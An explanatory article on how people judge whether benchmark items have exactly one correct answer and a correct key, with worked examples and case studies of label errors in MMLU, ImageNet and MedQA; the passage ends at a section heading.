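# Human validity judging of benchmark questions: finding items with no, one or several correct answers

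## What it takes for a benchmark question to be valid

In human validity judging, people read the questions of an AI benchmark one by one and decide whether each has exactly one correct answer, and whether the stored answer is that one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, above all large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to a word problem, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the answer equals the stored one. In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching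 for at least part of their scoring.

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines a multiple-choice question as a text plus a set of choices, one of them right and the others plausible but wrong. An *item* is the question together with its options and stored answer. The stored answer is the *key*, and the options the writer means to be wrong are *distractors*. A model's score is the share of items on which its choice matches the key.

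Answers are scored against a key without anyone rereading the question, so the score is fair only if exactly one option is correct and the key names it. Educators have long made this an explicit rule. Haladyna and Downing's 1989 guidelines for test writers, quoted by Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, include "Make sure there is one and only one correct option". Benchmark builders have been less strict. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, contain errors.

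### One question under every verdict

The question "Which of these numbers is prime?" is valid with the options 4, 6, 7 and 9 and the key 7, because 7 is the only prime among them. If the options are 4, 6, 8 and 9, none is prime, so the question is a *no-answer item* whatever the key. If they are 4, 5, 7 and 9, both 5 and 7 are prime, so it is a *multiple-answer item*, and a model that correctly picks 5 gets no point if the key is 7. If the options are 4, 6, 7 and 9 but the key is 9, the question and options are sound but the item has a *wrong key*.

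| Options | Key | Correct options | Verdict | Average credit for a solver who knows the primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7, 9 | 7 | 7 | valid | 1 |
| 4, 6, 8, 9 | 9 | none | no-answer item | 1/4 |
| 4, 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 5 and 7 | multiple-answer item | 1/2 |
| 4, 6, 7, 9 | 9 | 7 | wrong key | 0 |

The last column is for a solver who can tell every prime from every non-prime and guesses evenly when that doesn't settle the choice. This solver does no better than random guessing on the item with no correct answer. The item with the wrong key is worse, because only a solver who mistakes 9 for a prime gets the point.

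Let T be the set of correct options and k the key. The item is valid when T = {k}. It is a no-answer item when T is empty and a multiple-answer item when T has two or more members. It has a wrong key when T has one member and k is not that member. These cases cover every clearly worded item that allows a single choice. An item can have two faults at once. For example, if a question asks which number is prime and offers 4, 5, 7 and 9 with the key 9, two options are correct and the key is neither of them. This is a multiple-answer item, because the definitions classify items first by the number of correct options.

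Real items of each kind are easy to find. One MMLU question asks for the number of energy levels of the nuclide manganese-55 and offers 3, 5, 8 and 4. If the question is about nuclear spin, the answer is 6, which is not an option, since a nucleus of spin 5/2 has 2 × 5/2 + 1 levels in a magnetic field. In another, from the formal logic questions that Gema and colleagues checked, the answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two are equivalent.

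An item has a definite number of correct answers only if its question is clear. Suppose the question is "Which number in the third row of the table is prime?", the options are "the first", "the second", "the third" and "the fourth", and the table is missing. If the row were 4, 6, 7 and 9, one option would be correct. If it were 4, 6, 8 and 9, none would be, and if it were 4, 5, 7 and 9, two would be. Without the table, the number of correct answers is undefined. Two judges who imagine different rows can reach different verdicts and seem to disagree about which numbers are prime, when the actual problem is the missing table. A judge therefore has to decide whether the item is clear before counting its correct answers.

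Gema and colleagues had their annotators follow this order. The annotator first checks whether the question is clear and contains enough information, then whether the options are clear, distinct and relevant. The annotator then decides whether none, one or several of the options are correct and, if exactly one is, compares it with the key. The annotator stops at the first fault, so each item gets a single label.

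Other researchers rate the same properties separately rather than in order. For *BenchBench* (2026), a study of automatically generated benchmarks, two people scored each item from 1 to 5 on ambiguity, correctness of the key, solvability and format, and also marked whether it had a fatal flaw. Separate ratings can record that an item is both vague and wrongly keyed. The ordered procedure records only the first fault, but its verdict is easier to act on. The labels also overlap. Gema and colleagues classify the question with the missing table as unclear, but nobody can answer it as written, so it could equally be called a no-answer item. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber use "unanswerable" even more broadly, for mislabelled items, ambiguous items and items with several correct choices. Counts from two audits (systematic checks of existing benchmarks) are comparable only if both classify such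 cases the same way.

Whether an item is valid also depends on its format. Moore and Diana (2026) point out in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* that having several defensible answers spoils an item that asks for the single best one, but not an item that lets the solver tick all that apply. A question without options can also have several correct answers, provided the key lists them all. For example, "Name a prime below 10" is a fair question if the key lists 2, 3, 5 and 7, but not if it lists only 7. A valid item is therefore clear, has either exactly one correct answer or a complete list of accepted answers, and is keyed correctly.

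Validity requires less than good item writing does. The rubric in *BenchMarker* has 19 rules, and having a unique right answer is one of them. Others require plausible distractors, sorted numerical options, and grammar that does not give the answer away. An item can break several of these other rules and still be valid in the sense used here, though it may be clumsy or too easy. Difficulty does not make an item invalid either. When every model fails an item, the answer key may be wrong or the question may just be hard, and someone has to read it to find out.

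### Where flaws come from

Much of MMLU consists of questions that students collected from free online sources, and copying introduced some of its flaws. Gema and colleagues describe chemistry questions that ran over several lines in the source. The extraction software treated part of the question as option A and dropped option D. Elsewhere, the source lists B as the answer, but MMLU lists C. If a benchmark needs four options and the source has five, dropping the correct one leaves a sound exam question with no correct answer, and nothing in the question shows that an option is missing.

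Questions can lose their context in the same way. One econometrics question in MMLU begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16", but equation 16 isn't included. Figures are often lost too. Moore and Diana cite work on questions written from lecture transcripts, where some questions depend on a diagram that students saw in the video and don't work without it.

Sometimes the writer never thought to state the context a question needs. MMLU's law and accounting questions assume United States rules without naming the country, so a correct answer under another legal system counts as an error. When a question doesn't specify a date, its correct answer can change over time. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark whose key names China as the world's most populous country. By 2025 the answer was India, so a model with current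 knowledge is marked wrong. Naming a year in the question would have prevented this. Some keys are out of date long before release. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, identifies an item in the 2024 benchmark ArabicMMLU whose key gives NATO 15 members. NATO has 32, and it last had 15 in 1982, before Spain joined.

Other wrong keys come from human error. The same developers report that the reference solution to one problem in an Arabic version of GSM8K miscounts the coins in the question. Reputable sources also disagree about some facts. For a question about perceived corruption among Ethiopian political parties in 2013, Gema and colleagues found one reputable source that seemed to support the key and another that contradicted it.

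Translation can introduce every one of these faults into a sound question. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of five English benchmarks into the languages of the European Union. In one Slovene item, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" were both translated as "Not wrong, Not wrong". If the original answer was "Not wrong, Not wrong", the item now has two correct options, only one of which is scored as correct. If it was "Not wrong, Wrong", the item no longer has a correct option. If it was neither, the item is still valid but has a redundant distractor. In other items, the translation moved a historical period from C.E. to B.C.E., or changed two miles to three kilometres in a calculation whose key was still based on miles.

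Human translators make such mistakes too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports a professionally translated maths problem in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday". *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a Chinese translation that left a quantity out of a problem about vacant apartments. The correct answer to the Chinese text was therefore 500, but the answer key remained 40. A Chinese reviewer concluded that the model had solved the problem it was given. An easy check that compares the numbers in all the translations of an item revealed this error, but it would have missed the changed weekday.

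Some errors in translated questions come from the original. Thellmann and colleagues found an English science question that says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. Correcting only the German version would leave the error in the English one.

### Item validity and construct validity

Whether a question is sound is separate from whether a test measures what its name suggests. The second property is called *construct validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Mathematical reasoning and intelligence are both constructs. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question.

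A competent person can judge whether an item is valid by reading it and working out the answer. To judge whether a benchmark measures the intended construct, researchers need to compare scores across many models and tests. For example, benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should rank models in broadly similar ways (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate less with tests of unrelated abilities than with each other (discriminant validity).

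This section covers the validity of individual items. A test can consist entirely of valid items and still fail to measure the ability it is meant to test. For example, a test of mathematical reasoning could contain a thousand flawless items of the form "Which of these numbers is prime?", all with numbers below 100. A model could get full marks from a memorised list of 25 primes, so its score would give a buyer almost no evidence about its reasoning. Invalid items still make a test worse, because they add errors unrelated to the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues therefore advise benchmark builders to verify the quality of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets.

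### Removing, rekeying and rewriting

There are three ways to deal with a flawed item. *Removing* it means dropping it from the test and scoring models on the rest. *Rekeying* it means keeping the question and options but replacing the key. *Rewriting* it means changing the question, the options or both.

The verdict on an item limits how it can be repaired. If the key is wrong, researchers only need to correct it, as in the prime question, where the key should be 7 instead of 9. The prompts haven't changed, so they can rescore old answers without rerunning any model. An item with no correct answer can't be fixed this way because none of its options is correct. In the prime question, someone would have to put a prime back among the options or remove the item. When an item has several correct answers, researchers usually replace the extra correct option with an incorrect one, though they can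 also change the key to accept either answer. An unclear item needs its missing context, and if that is a table nobody can find, the item has to be removed.

Removing a flawed question is the simplest fix and guarantees that the fault is gone, but it shrinks the test and may leave few questions on some topics if flaws cluster there. Rewriting keeps the topic but may change what the question tests. In a pilot described by Moore and Diana, an automated system revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Reviewers judged 17 of the results free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested what the originals had tested. Repairs can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, added distractors written by a language model, and *BenchMarker* found that this left some questions with more than one correct answer. A rewritten question therefore needs the same check as the original.

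Audit teams differ in how they decide whether to remove or repair flawed items. The Jais developers removed the items they judged flawed. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts vote under a rule that favours repair. At least three experts had to vote on each item, and at least two-thirds had to agree on whether it needed any change. If they agreed that it did, the item was removed only when votes for removal exceeded votes for revision, so a tie kept it. A vote of "revise or remove" counted as half a vote for each. Gema and colleagues left the original MMLU unchanged and published a verdict for each question they had checked, with a suggested answer where the annotator had one, so that anyone running the benchmark can decide which items to drop and which answer keys to correct.

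## Ten machine learning test sets checked by crowdworkers

Many older machine learning benchmarks test classifiers, programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. Their items are structured like multiple-choice questions: the image or text is the question, the classes are the options, and the stored label is the key. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten such test sets, six of images, three of texts and one of sounds. They made the first systematic count of label errors across so many standard test sets. They were also early to ask workers, on a large scale, for a simple judgment of whether an example shows one given class, another, both or neither.

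One of the ten was ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image recognition. Researchers score models on its 50,000 validation images because the labels of the official test set aren't public. ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each class and asked crowdworkers whether each picture contained an object of that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the workers saw only the proposed label and were told to ignore other objects, so a label only had to look acceptable on its own. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car", which is plausible until one notices that "school bus" is also one of the classes.

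### Choosing suspects with confident learning

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had crowdworkers check only the examples that an algorithm had flagged, because the test sets were too large to check in full. Five judgments on every ImageNet image would have meant 250,000 judgments, and QuickDraw, another of the sets, has 50 million drawings. The algorithm, confident learning, compares a model's predicted probabilities with the stored labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced it in *Confident Learning* (2019).

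First, a trained classifier gives each example a probability for every class. The classifier must not have trained on that example, or it could simply repeat a wrong label from memory. The algorithm then computes a threshold for each class j, which is the average probability of j among the examples labelled j:

t_j = mean of p(j | x) over all examples x with the label j

An example counts as probably belonging to class j if the model gives that class a probability of at least t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, the example counts towards the one with the highest probability. Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". If the model gives an image labelled "fox" a probability of 0.85 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the image counts as a dog with a fox label. If the model gives 0.70 for dog and 0.25 for fox, the image isn't counted, even though dog is the more likely class.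 The model usually gives dogs a probability higher than 0.70, so this is weak evidence that the image shows a dog.

These counts form a table with the stored labels as rows and the probable classes as columns. The algorithm scales each row to sum to the number of examples with that label. It then estimates the error rate as the share of examples off the diagonal, where the two classes differ, and flags that share of the examples. To choose them, it scores each example by taking the probability of the stored label and subtracting the highest probability of any other class. The fox image above scores 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75. The examples with the lowest scores are flagged. On ImageNet there were 5,440 of them, 10.9% of the images, so people only had to check those.

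The method assumes that the chance of a particular mislabelling depends only on the true class. This is partly reasonable, since a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". But an unusual picture can mislead the classifier even when the label is right. One flagged image, correctly labelled as a kind of aeroplane, shows the view from inside a cockpit, with only part of the plane's nose visible.

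### Given label, suggested label, both or neither

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, independently judged each flagged example. They saw it beside typical examples of the stored class and of the class the model suggested, in random order so that position didn't reveal which was stored. They could choose the first class, the second, both or neither. Workers earned one cent per judgment, or $7.20 an hour at an estimated five seconds per image, and the checking cost $1,623.29 in total. For the two largest sets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, they checked only random samples of the flagged examples.

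An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the stored label. Northcutt and colleagues then sorted the errors by what the majority had chosen instead. On ImageNet, the 5,440 suspects divided as follows:

| Choice of at least three workers | Class | Example (stored label, suggestion) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| stored label | no error | | 2,524 |
| suggested label | correctable | white stork, black stork | 1,428 |
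| both | multi-label | mantis, fence | 597 |
| neither | neither | polar bear, elephant | 293 |
| no such majority | non-agreement | eel, flatworm | 598 |

The last four rows add up to 2,916 errors, 5.8% of the validation set. A vote for "both" does not count as a vote for the stored label. If the stored label is "mantis" and two workers choose it while three choose "both", the image counts as an error, even though all five saw a mantis. Counting it is defensible because an image that shows two classes is a multiple-answer item, but its stored label isn't wrong. A majority of workers rejected the stored label, in favour of the suggestion or of neither class, on 1,721 images, or 3.4% of the set.

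The workers compared each image with only two of the 1,000 classes, so "neither" can mean that the correct class is among the other 998 (a wrong key) or that the image shows none of the classes (a no-answer item). Where no majority of workers agreed, the label may be correct. Such cases make up 552 of the 725 errors counted in IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where the tone of a review can be hard to judge.

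### Why 3.3% is a lower bound

On average across the ten sets, workers confirmed 51% of the errors the algorithm flagged, and the error rate was at least 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to an estimated 10.1% in QuickDraw, a set of drawings by players of an online game. These are minimum figures because every item the algorithm did not flag was counted as correct.

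To estimate how many errors the flagging had missed, the study's three authors and an experienced data labeller reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with five seconds for the crowdworkers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, errors in unflagged images add about 14 percentage points to the estimated error rate for the whole set, bringing it close to 20%.

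Much of that 20% consists of images that show two classes, which account for 91 of the 160 errors among the unflagged images. The figures imply an error rate of roughly 9% if only images whose stored label the reviewers rejected count as errors.

The review also shows that workers offered a suggested label sometimes accept it when neither label is correct. On the same 934 flagged images, the crowd chose the suggested label 205 times and the experts 165 times, while the crowd chose "neither" 53 times and the experts 99 times. In one case, workers accepted the suggestion "scorpion" for an image labelled "tick" that shows a camel spider, which is neither. Northcutt and colleagues admit that even a correction on which all five workers agreed can be wrong, though they describe such cases as rare.

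### Larger models and wrong labels

Removing or correcting the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. On the 1,428 correctable images alone, however, correcting the labels changed the ranking greatly. NASNet-Large matched the wrong stored labels most often (19.6% of these images) but ranked 29th on the corrected labels, matching 66.3%. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, matched the stored labels least often (6.5%) and the corrected labels most often (82.4%).

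One explanation is that larger models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels. Beyer and colleagues had found a similar effect in images that show several classes. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the stored label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two strong models matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which of the correct labels ImageNet usually stores for these images.

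Size can't fully explain this, however. Two published versions of the same network, ResNet-50, came 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels, and AlexNet, an early and weak model, came last. A ResNet-50 had also flagged the images and produced the suggested new labels, which may favour models that make similar predictions. Northcutt and colleagues do not establish the cause.

The researchers also simulated test sets with more wrong labels by randomly removing correctly labelled images. Correctable images, those with a wrong label that can be replaced by a right one, make up 2.9% of ImageNet once images without a clear answer are excluded. When their share reaches about 9%, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on corrected labels, because its lead on those images then outweighs its deficit on the others. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a similar reversal between two networks depends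 on only 18 correctable images, of which one network got 12 right and the other 7.

### Relabelling ImageNet

Accepting every correct label avoids the problem of the "both" vote. Beyer and colleagues had already tried this in 2020. They used a group of models to propose labels, kept the stored label wherever all the models agreed with it, and sent the remaining 24,889 images to crowdworkers. Five workers checked each image, seeing up to eight proposed labels at once and answering yes, no or maybe to each. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and a model gets the point if it names any of an image's labels. The other 3,163 images had no label left and were removed from the test.

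Studies that corrected ImageNet's labels often reached different answers. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared the corrections from several earlier studies. More than one study had reviewed 57% of the validation images, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the set. Some images have no single right answer because the classes themselves are flawed. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, South American wild cats and actual tigers. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a review of the mistakes that remained on ImageNet, expert labellers therefore merged overlapping classes before counting errors.

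The most thorough relabelling so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. They studied the images and revised the class definitions before labelling anything, then drew a box around each object. Their counts can be sorted by the definitions used here for benchmark questions:

| Verdict | Images | Share |
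|---|---|---|
| valid: one class, which is the stored one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| wrong key: one class, but another is stored | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| several classes, including the stored one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| several classes, without the stored one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| no ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The stored label is wrong for the images in the second, fourth and fifth rows, about 12% of the total. More than 40% of ImageNet's validation images do not meet the stricter standard of having exactly one correct answer.

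The number of multiple-answer items depends on how closely annotators look. The team first asked them to mark every visible object, and they found things like a sock a few dozen pixels wide in a picture of a fountain. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. Even under this rule, a third of the images have several labels, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier relabellings. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and seeing model predictions while they worked may have influenced them.

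With the new labels, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1 percentage points, while EVA-02, the best of the classifiers trained on ImageNet, gained almost nothing. EVA-02 still leads overall, 91.4% to 77.6%, but on the 2,763 images whose stored label is wrong, it scores 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scores 46.1%. This fits the 2021 finding that the models with the best scores on the stored labels can do worse than other models where those labels are wrong.

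### Images that every model gets wrong

When a benchmark becomes too easy, builders often make a harder one from the examples that current models fail. Models also fail examples with wrong labels, so this procedure collects label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026) measured how many. All 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers in its main analysis missed the same 1,892 validation images. By the labels of Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these are wrongly labelled, compared with 11.1% of all images (Guo leaves out uncertain cases and treats duplicate classes as equivalent). By the 2020 labels of Beyer and colleagues, the share is 69%. About one in five wrongly labelled images were missed by all 66 classifiers, compared with about one in sixty correctly labelled ones.

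Of the images that every classifier missed, a further 26% have a correct label but show several classes. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants. Guo also ranked all the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the stored label, much as confident learning does, and kept the same number with the lowest confidence. Of those, 58% had wrong labels. Selecting images that every classifier missed therefore finds label errors about as well as a method designed to find them, but the benchmark builder keeps those images instead of sending them for checking, as an auditor would.

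This affects some published benchmarks more than others. ImageNet-Hard kept images that one model misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored models only against the classes present, the best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. In ImageNet-A, another set built from model failures, one annotator found wrong labels in 10% of the images that could be decided, no more than in ImageNet. This may be partly because its builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the models had failed.

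Images that most classifiers get wrong can still be a hard test after those with faulty labels are removed. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings gave the dataset's label and no other. Another 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and still only 44% on the 444 that were kept.

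## MedQA questions checked by clinicians

MedQA is a popular benchmark of medical exam questions, which take medical training to judge. Its English test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Most describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a treatment decision. Saab, Tu and colleagues had physicians check the whole test set while evaluating Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical language models (*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, 2024).

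Med-Gemini matched the answer key on 91.1% of the questions, a record at the time. GPT-4 with specialised prompts had set the previous record of 90.2%. The scores differ by about 11 questions, so a small number of faulty items could have changed which model came first.

### Answering before the key is shown

The physicians filled in a form with two steps. In the first, they saw the question and its four options, without the key, and answered up to four questions:

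1. Is any of the options appropriate?
2. If so, which one or ones?
3. Does the question refer to information that is missing, such as a figure or lab results?
4. If so, would having that information change your answer?

In the second step, physicians saw the answer key and reported whether their answer had changed. Those who said yes answered the first two questions again.

Hiding the answer key at first keeps it from biasing physicians' answers about missing information. Suppose a question refers to a heart tracing that isn't there. A physician who knows the official answer can read the rest of the case as pointing to it and conclude that the tracing wasn't needed. Without the key, the physician has to try to answer from the text alone. The fourth question separates figures that only illustrate the text from figures needed to find the answer.

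Letting physicians select several options keeps questions with two equally good answers from being mistaken for questions with disputed answers or wrong keys. If the form allows only one option, some physicians will pick the first good answer and some the second. Their choices will look like disagreement, or like evidence of a wrong key if most of them happen to pick the option that the key doesn't name. Requiring one choice would also hide questions with no correct answer, since physicians who found every option inappropriate would still have to pick one.

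The physicians see the key at the end because a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the key is wrong. They may have misread the case or forgotten a fact, and seeing the key can help them notice. An answer counts against the key only if the physician still leaves the key out after seeing it. This makes false alarms less likely, but some physicians may defer to an official answer they should have rejected.

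Saab and colleagues call a question ambiguous if the physician's final answer includes more than one option, and they record a label error if it leaves out the keyed answer. Their label errors therefore include questions with no correct answer as well as those with a wrong key, because a physician who finds no option appropriate also leaves out the keyed answer.

### Three physicians per question

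Eighteen US primary care physicians took part, and at least three rated each question. They took 255 seconds per question on average, about fifty times as long as the crowdworkers spent on an ImageNet picture. At that rate, three ratings for every question take about 270 hours. The physicians weren't instructed to consult reference works, but they could have done so. All of them worked in primary care, while the questions cover many specialties.

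The researchers combined the ratings by simulating committees. For each question they drew three ratings at random, with replacement, so one physician's rating could count two or three times. They applied either a majority or a unanimous vote, repeated the procedure 1,000 times and averaged the results. This shows how much the results depend on which physicians rated a question. If one of three physicians finds a fault, a majority vote confirms it in 7 of the 27 possible draws (26%) and a unanimous vote in 1 (4%). If two physicians find it, the figures are 20 (74%) and 8 (30%).

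Under the unanimous rule, 7.4% of the questions, or about 94, were unfit for testing:

| Fault | Share of questions | Individual ratings that agree with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| missing information | 3.8% | 94.0% |
| label error | 2.9% | 87.6% |
| several defensible answers | 0.7% | 94.6% |

Saab and colleagues cite the percentages in the last column as support for excluding these questions. The percentages are weaker support than they seem, because faults are rare and most of the agreement is on questions where nobody saw a problem. A physician who never reported a label error would agree with the unanimous vote on about 97% of the questions, more often than the real physicians did. A chance-corrected measure would have shown whether the physicians found faults in the same questions.

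The physicians agreed much less on the answers to the medical questions themselves. The options chosen by two physicians overlapped by about 50% on average before the key was revealed and about 75% afterwards. The key may have reminded physicians of things they had overlooked or persuaded them to give up sound answers. The form can't distinguish these explanations, but the change is large enough to show why the order of the steps matters.

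### Med-Gemini's score after filtering

Removing questions that committees unanimously judged to have missing information or label errors raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Using majority votes instead raised it to 92.9% but discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. The voting rule therefore affected the size of the test more than the score. Removing questions with label errors changed accuracy the most, while removing those with missing information or several defensible answers made no significant difference.

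Med-Gemini made mistakes more often on the faulty questions, but most of its mistakes were on other questions. It missed about 113 questions in total, and the numbers imply that roughly 97 of these passed the unanimous filter and that the model matched the key on about four-fifths of the questions the filter removed. In some of these cases, the text may have been enough without the figure, or the physicians may have been wrong about the key. The model may also have learned which answers MedQA tends to mark as correct, since the researchers had trained it on more than 10,000 other MedQA questions.

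Later models scored higher. *MedXpertQA* (2025) lists a score of 96.0% for OpenAI's o1, so it missed fewer questions than the physicians had judged unfit. In September 2026, the best of the fourteen models tested in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reached 94.7%. At this level, a further gain of a point or two could just as easily come from matching doubtful answer keys as from better medical ability.

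### Questions about the best next step

Most MedQA questions ask for the "best", "most likely" or "most appropriate" option, so answering them means ranking the options. Whether a scan is "the best next step", for example, depends on what else is listed. A doctor might reasonably do several of the things listed, and the item is valid only if one of them is clearly better than the rest. Saab and colleagues admit that this is often hard to establish.

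After questions with missing information or label errors were excluded, the physicians selected an average of 1.065 options per question before seeing the answer key and 1.119 afterwards. Some had evidently added the official answer to their own choice instead of switching to it. The number of items judged to have multiple answers thus depends partly on when judges see the key, since a physician may find the official answer defensible only after it is pointed out.

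Whether a question has a single correct answer also depends on the number of options. MedQA has a five-option version and a four-option version, which leaves out one wrong option at random, as *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) explains. If one of the four distractors is also a defensible answer, it has a one-in-four chance of being left out. The question would then have two defensible answers in the five-option version but only one in the four-option version, which Google's physicians checked.

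Removing the options from a question can give it several correct answers, because "which of the following" no longer limits the choice. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), which presents a set of medical models that read images as well as text, rephrased exam questions in this way. Medical experts who graded the models' answers could also mark a question as ambiguous, for instance because several answers could be valid. The study removed the 3 questions, out of 108, that at least two experts marked as ambiguous.

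### British-trained clinicians and American questions

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians with mostly British training judge 319 American questions from the five-option version of MedQA. They wanted examples of sound and flawed reasoning for research on how people can supervise AI systems. Clinical guidelines differ between countries, so the best next step for a patient in the United States may not be the best one in Britain.

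Two clinicians answered each question. One was always the same doctor, an international resident who had passed a British postgraduate exam. The other came from a pool of nine, seven of whom were licensed in the UK. Both clinicians could search the internet, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. They never saw the answer key, but they saw a long answer by GPT-4, which they also had to evaluate.

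Neither clinician chose the key on 97 of the 319 questions (30%). Recchia and colleagues give three possible reasons: the question was hard and both clinicians got it wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differ. They marked the 97 questions as unreliable and left them out of their main results. The 30% figure can't be used to estimate how much of MedQA is faulty, because the researchers deliberately chose questions so that GPT-4 would miss 80% of them. Choosing questions that a model gets wrong also selects for wrong keys, as it did with ImageNet. The researchers also didn't show the clinicians the key afterwards, so nobody knows how many of the 97 keys the clinicians would have accepted.

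Differences in training probably explain only part of the result. Agreement with the answer key ranged from 50.7% to 58.8% across the pool. One member who had passed all the American licensing exams agreed with the key on 57.1% of the questions, the same rate as a British doctor still completing registration. These two doctors answered only 35 questions each, however, which is too few to rule out a real effect of training.

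GPT-4's answer may also have influenced the clinicians. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set. For the doctor who answered every question, agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The pool's answers hardly changed. Hiding the key is therefore not enough to keep a judgment independent if the screen shows another suggested answer.

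Questions that ask for the "best" answer can also be doubtful if an option is missing. Recchia and colleagues also collected 55 surgical questions with two options each. The main medical reviewer always preferred the official answer, but noted that in two cases the best choice wasn't listed. Such a question is valid if it asks which of the two options is better, but has no correct answer if it asks what the surgeon should do.

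### Lost figures and missing words

Medical exams often include photographs, scans and tracings, which text-only benchmarks drop. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, shows that MedQA still has questions that originally came with such images. A practising physician reviewed samples from MedQA and three other benchmarks, checking whether each question was clear, gave enough clinical context and had appropriate answers.

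One MedQA question describes a woman who is embarrassed about her nails and asks which other finding is most likely. It refers to a missing photograph, and the text doesn't describe what is wrong with the nails. Another asks for the next step in treating a man with chest pain, a fast, irregular pulse and low blood pressure, and refers to a missing heart tracing. The reviewer judged both unanswerable. The second gives other clues, so some physicians might say that the tracing wouldn't change their answer. Google's form would record that difference, unlike a simple label of "missing figure".

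In MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the reviewer found questions with missing words or options. One question asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, but its options are just "A", "B", "C" and "D". Another asks when "blockers" are indicated, probably meaning beta blockers. In CareQA, based on Spanish exams, one question asks how to treat a diabetic patient with a painful, infected swelling. The reviewer noted that the patient needs both antibiotics and surgical drainage, but no option offers both.

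Some medical questions have plainly wrong answer keys. Medical students who cleaned existing benchmarks for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The options included the fifth nerve, which is correct, but the key listed the ninth.

The *Medmarks* review had only one reviewer and gives no error rates, so it shows what kinds of faults remain but not how common they are. The 2024 check has not changed how researchers use MedQA either. For example, Nananukul and Kejriwal, who also used agreement among models to flag suspect answer keys, still scored their models on all 1,273 questions.

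### Correcting the keys of MedCalc-Bench

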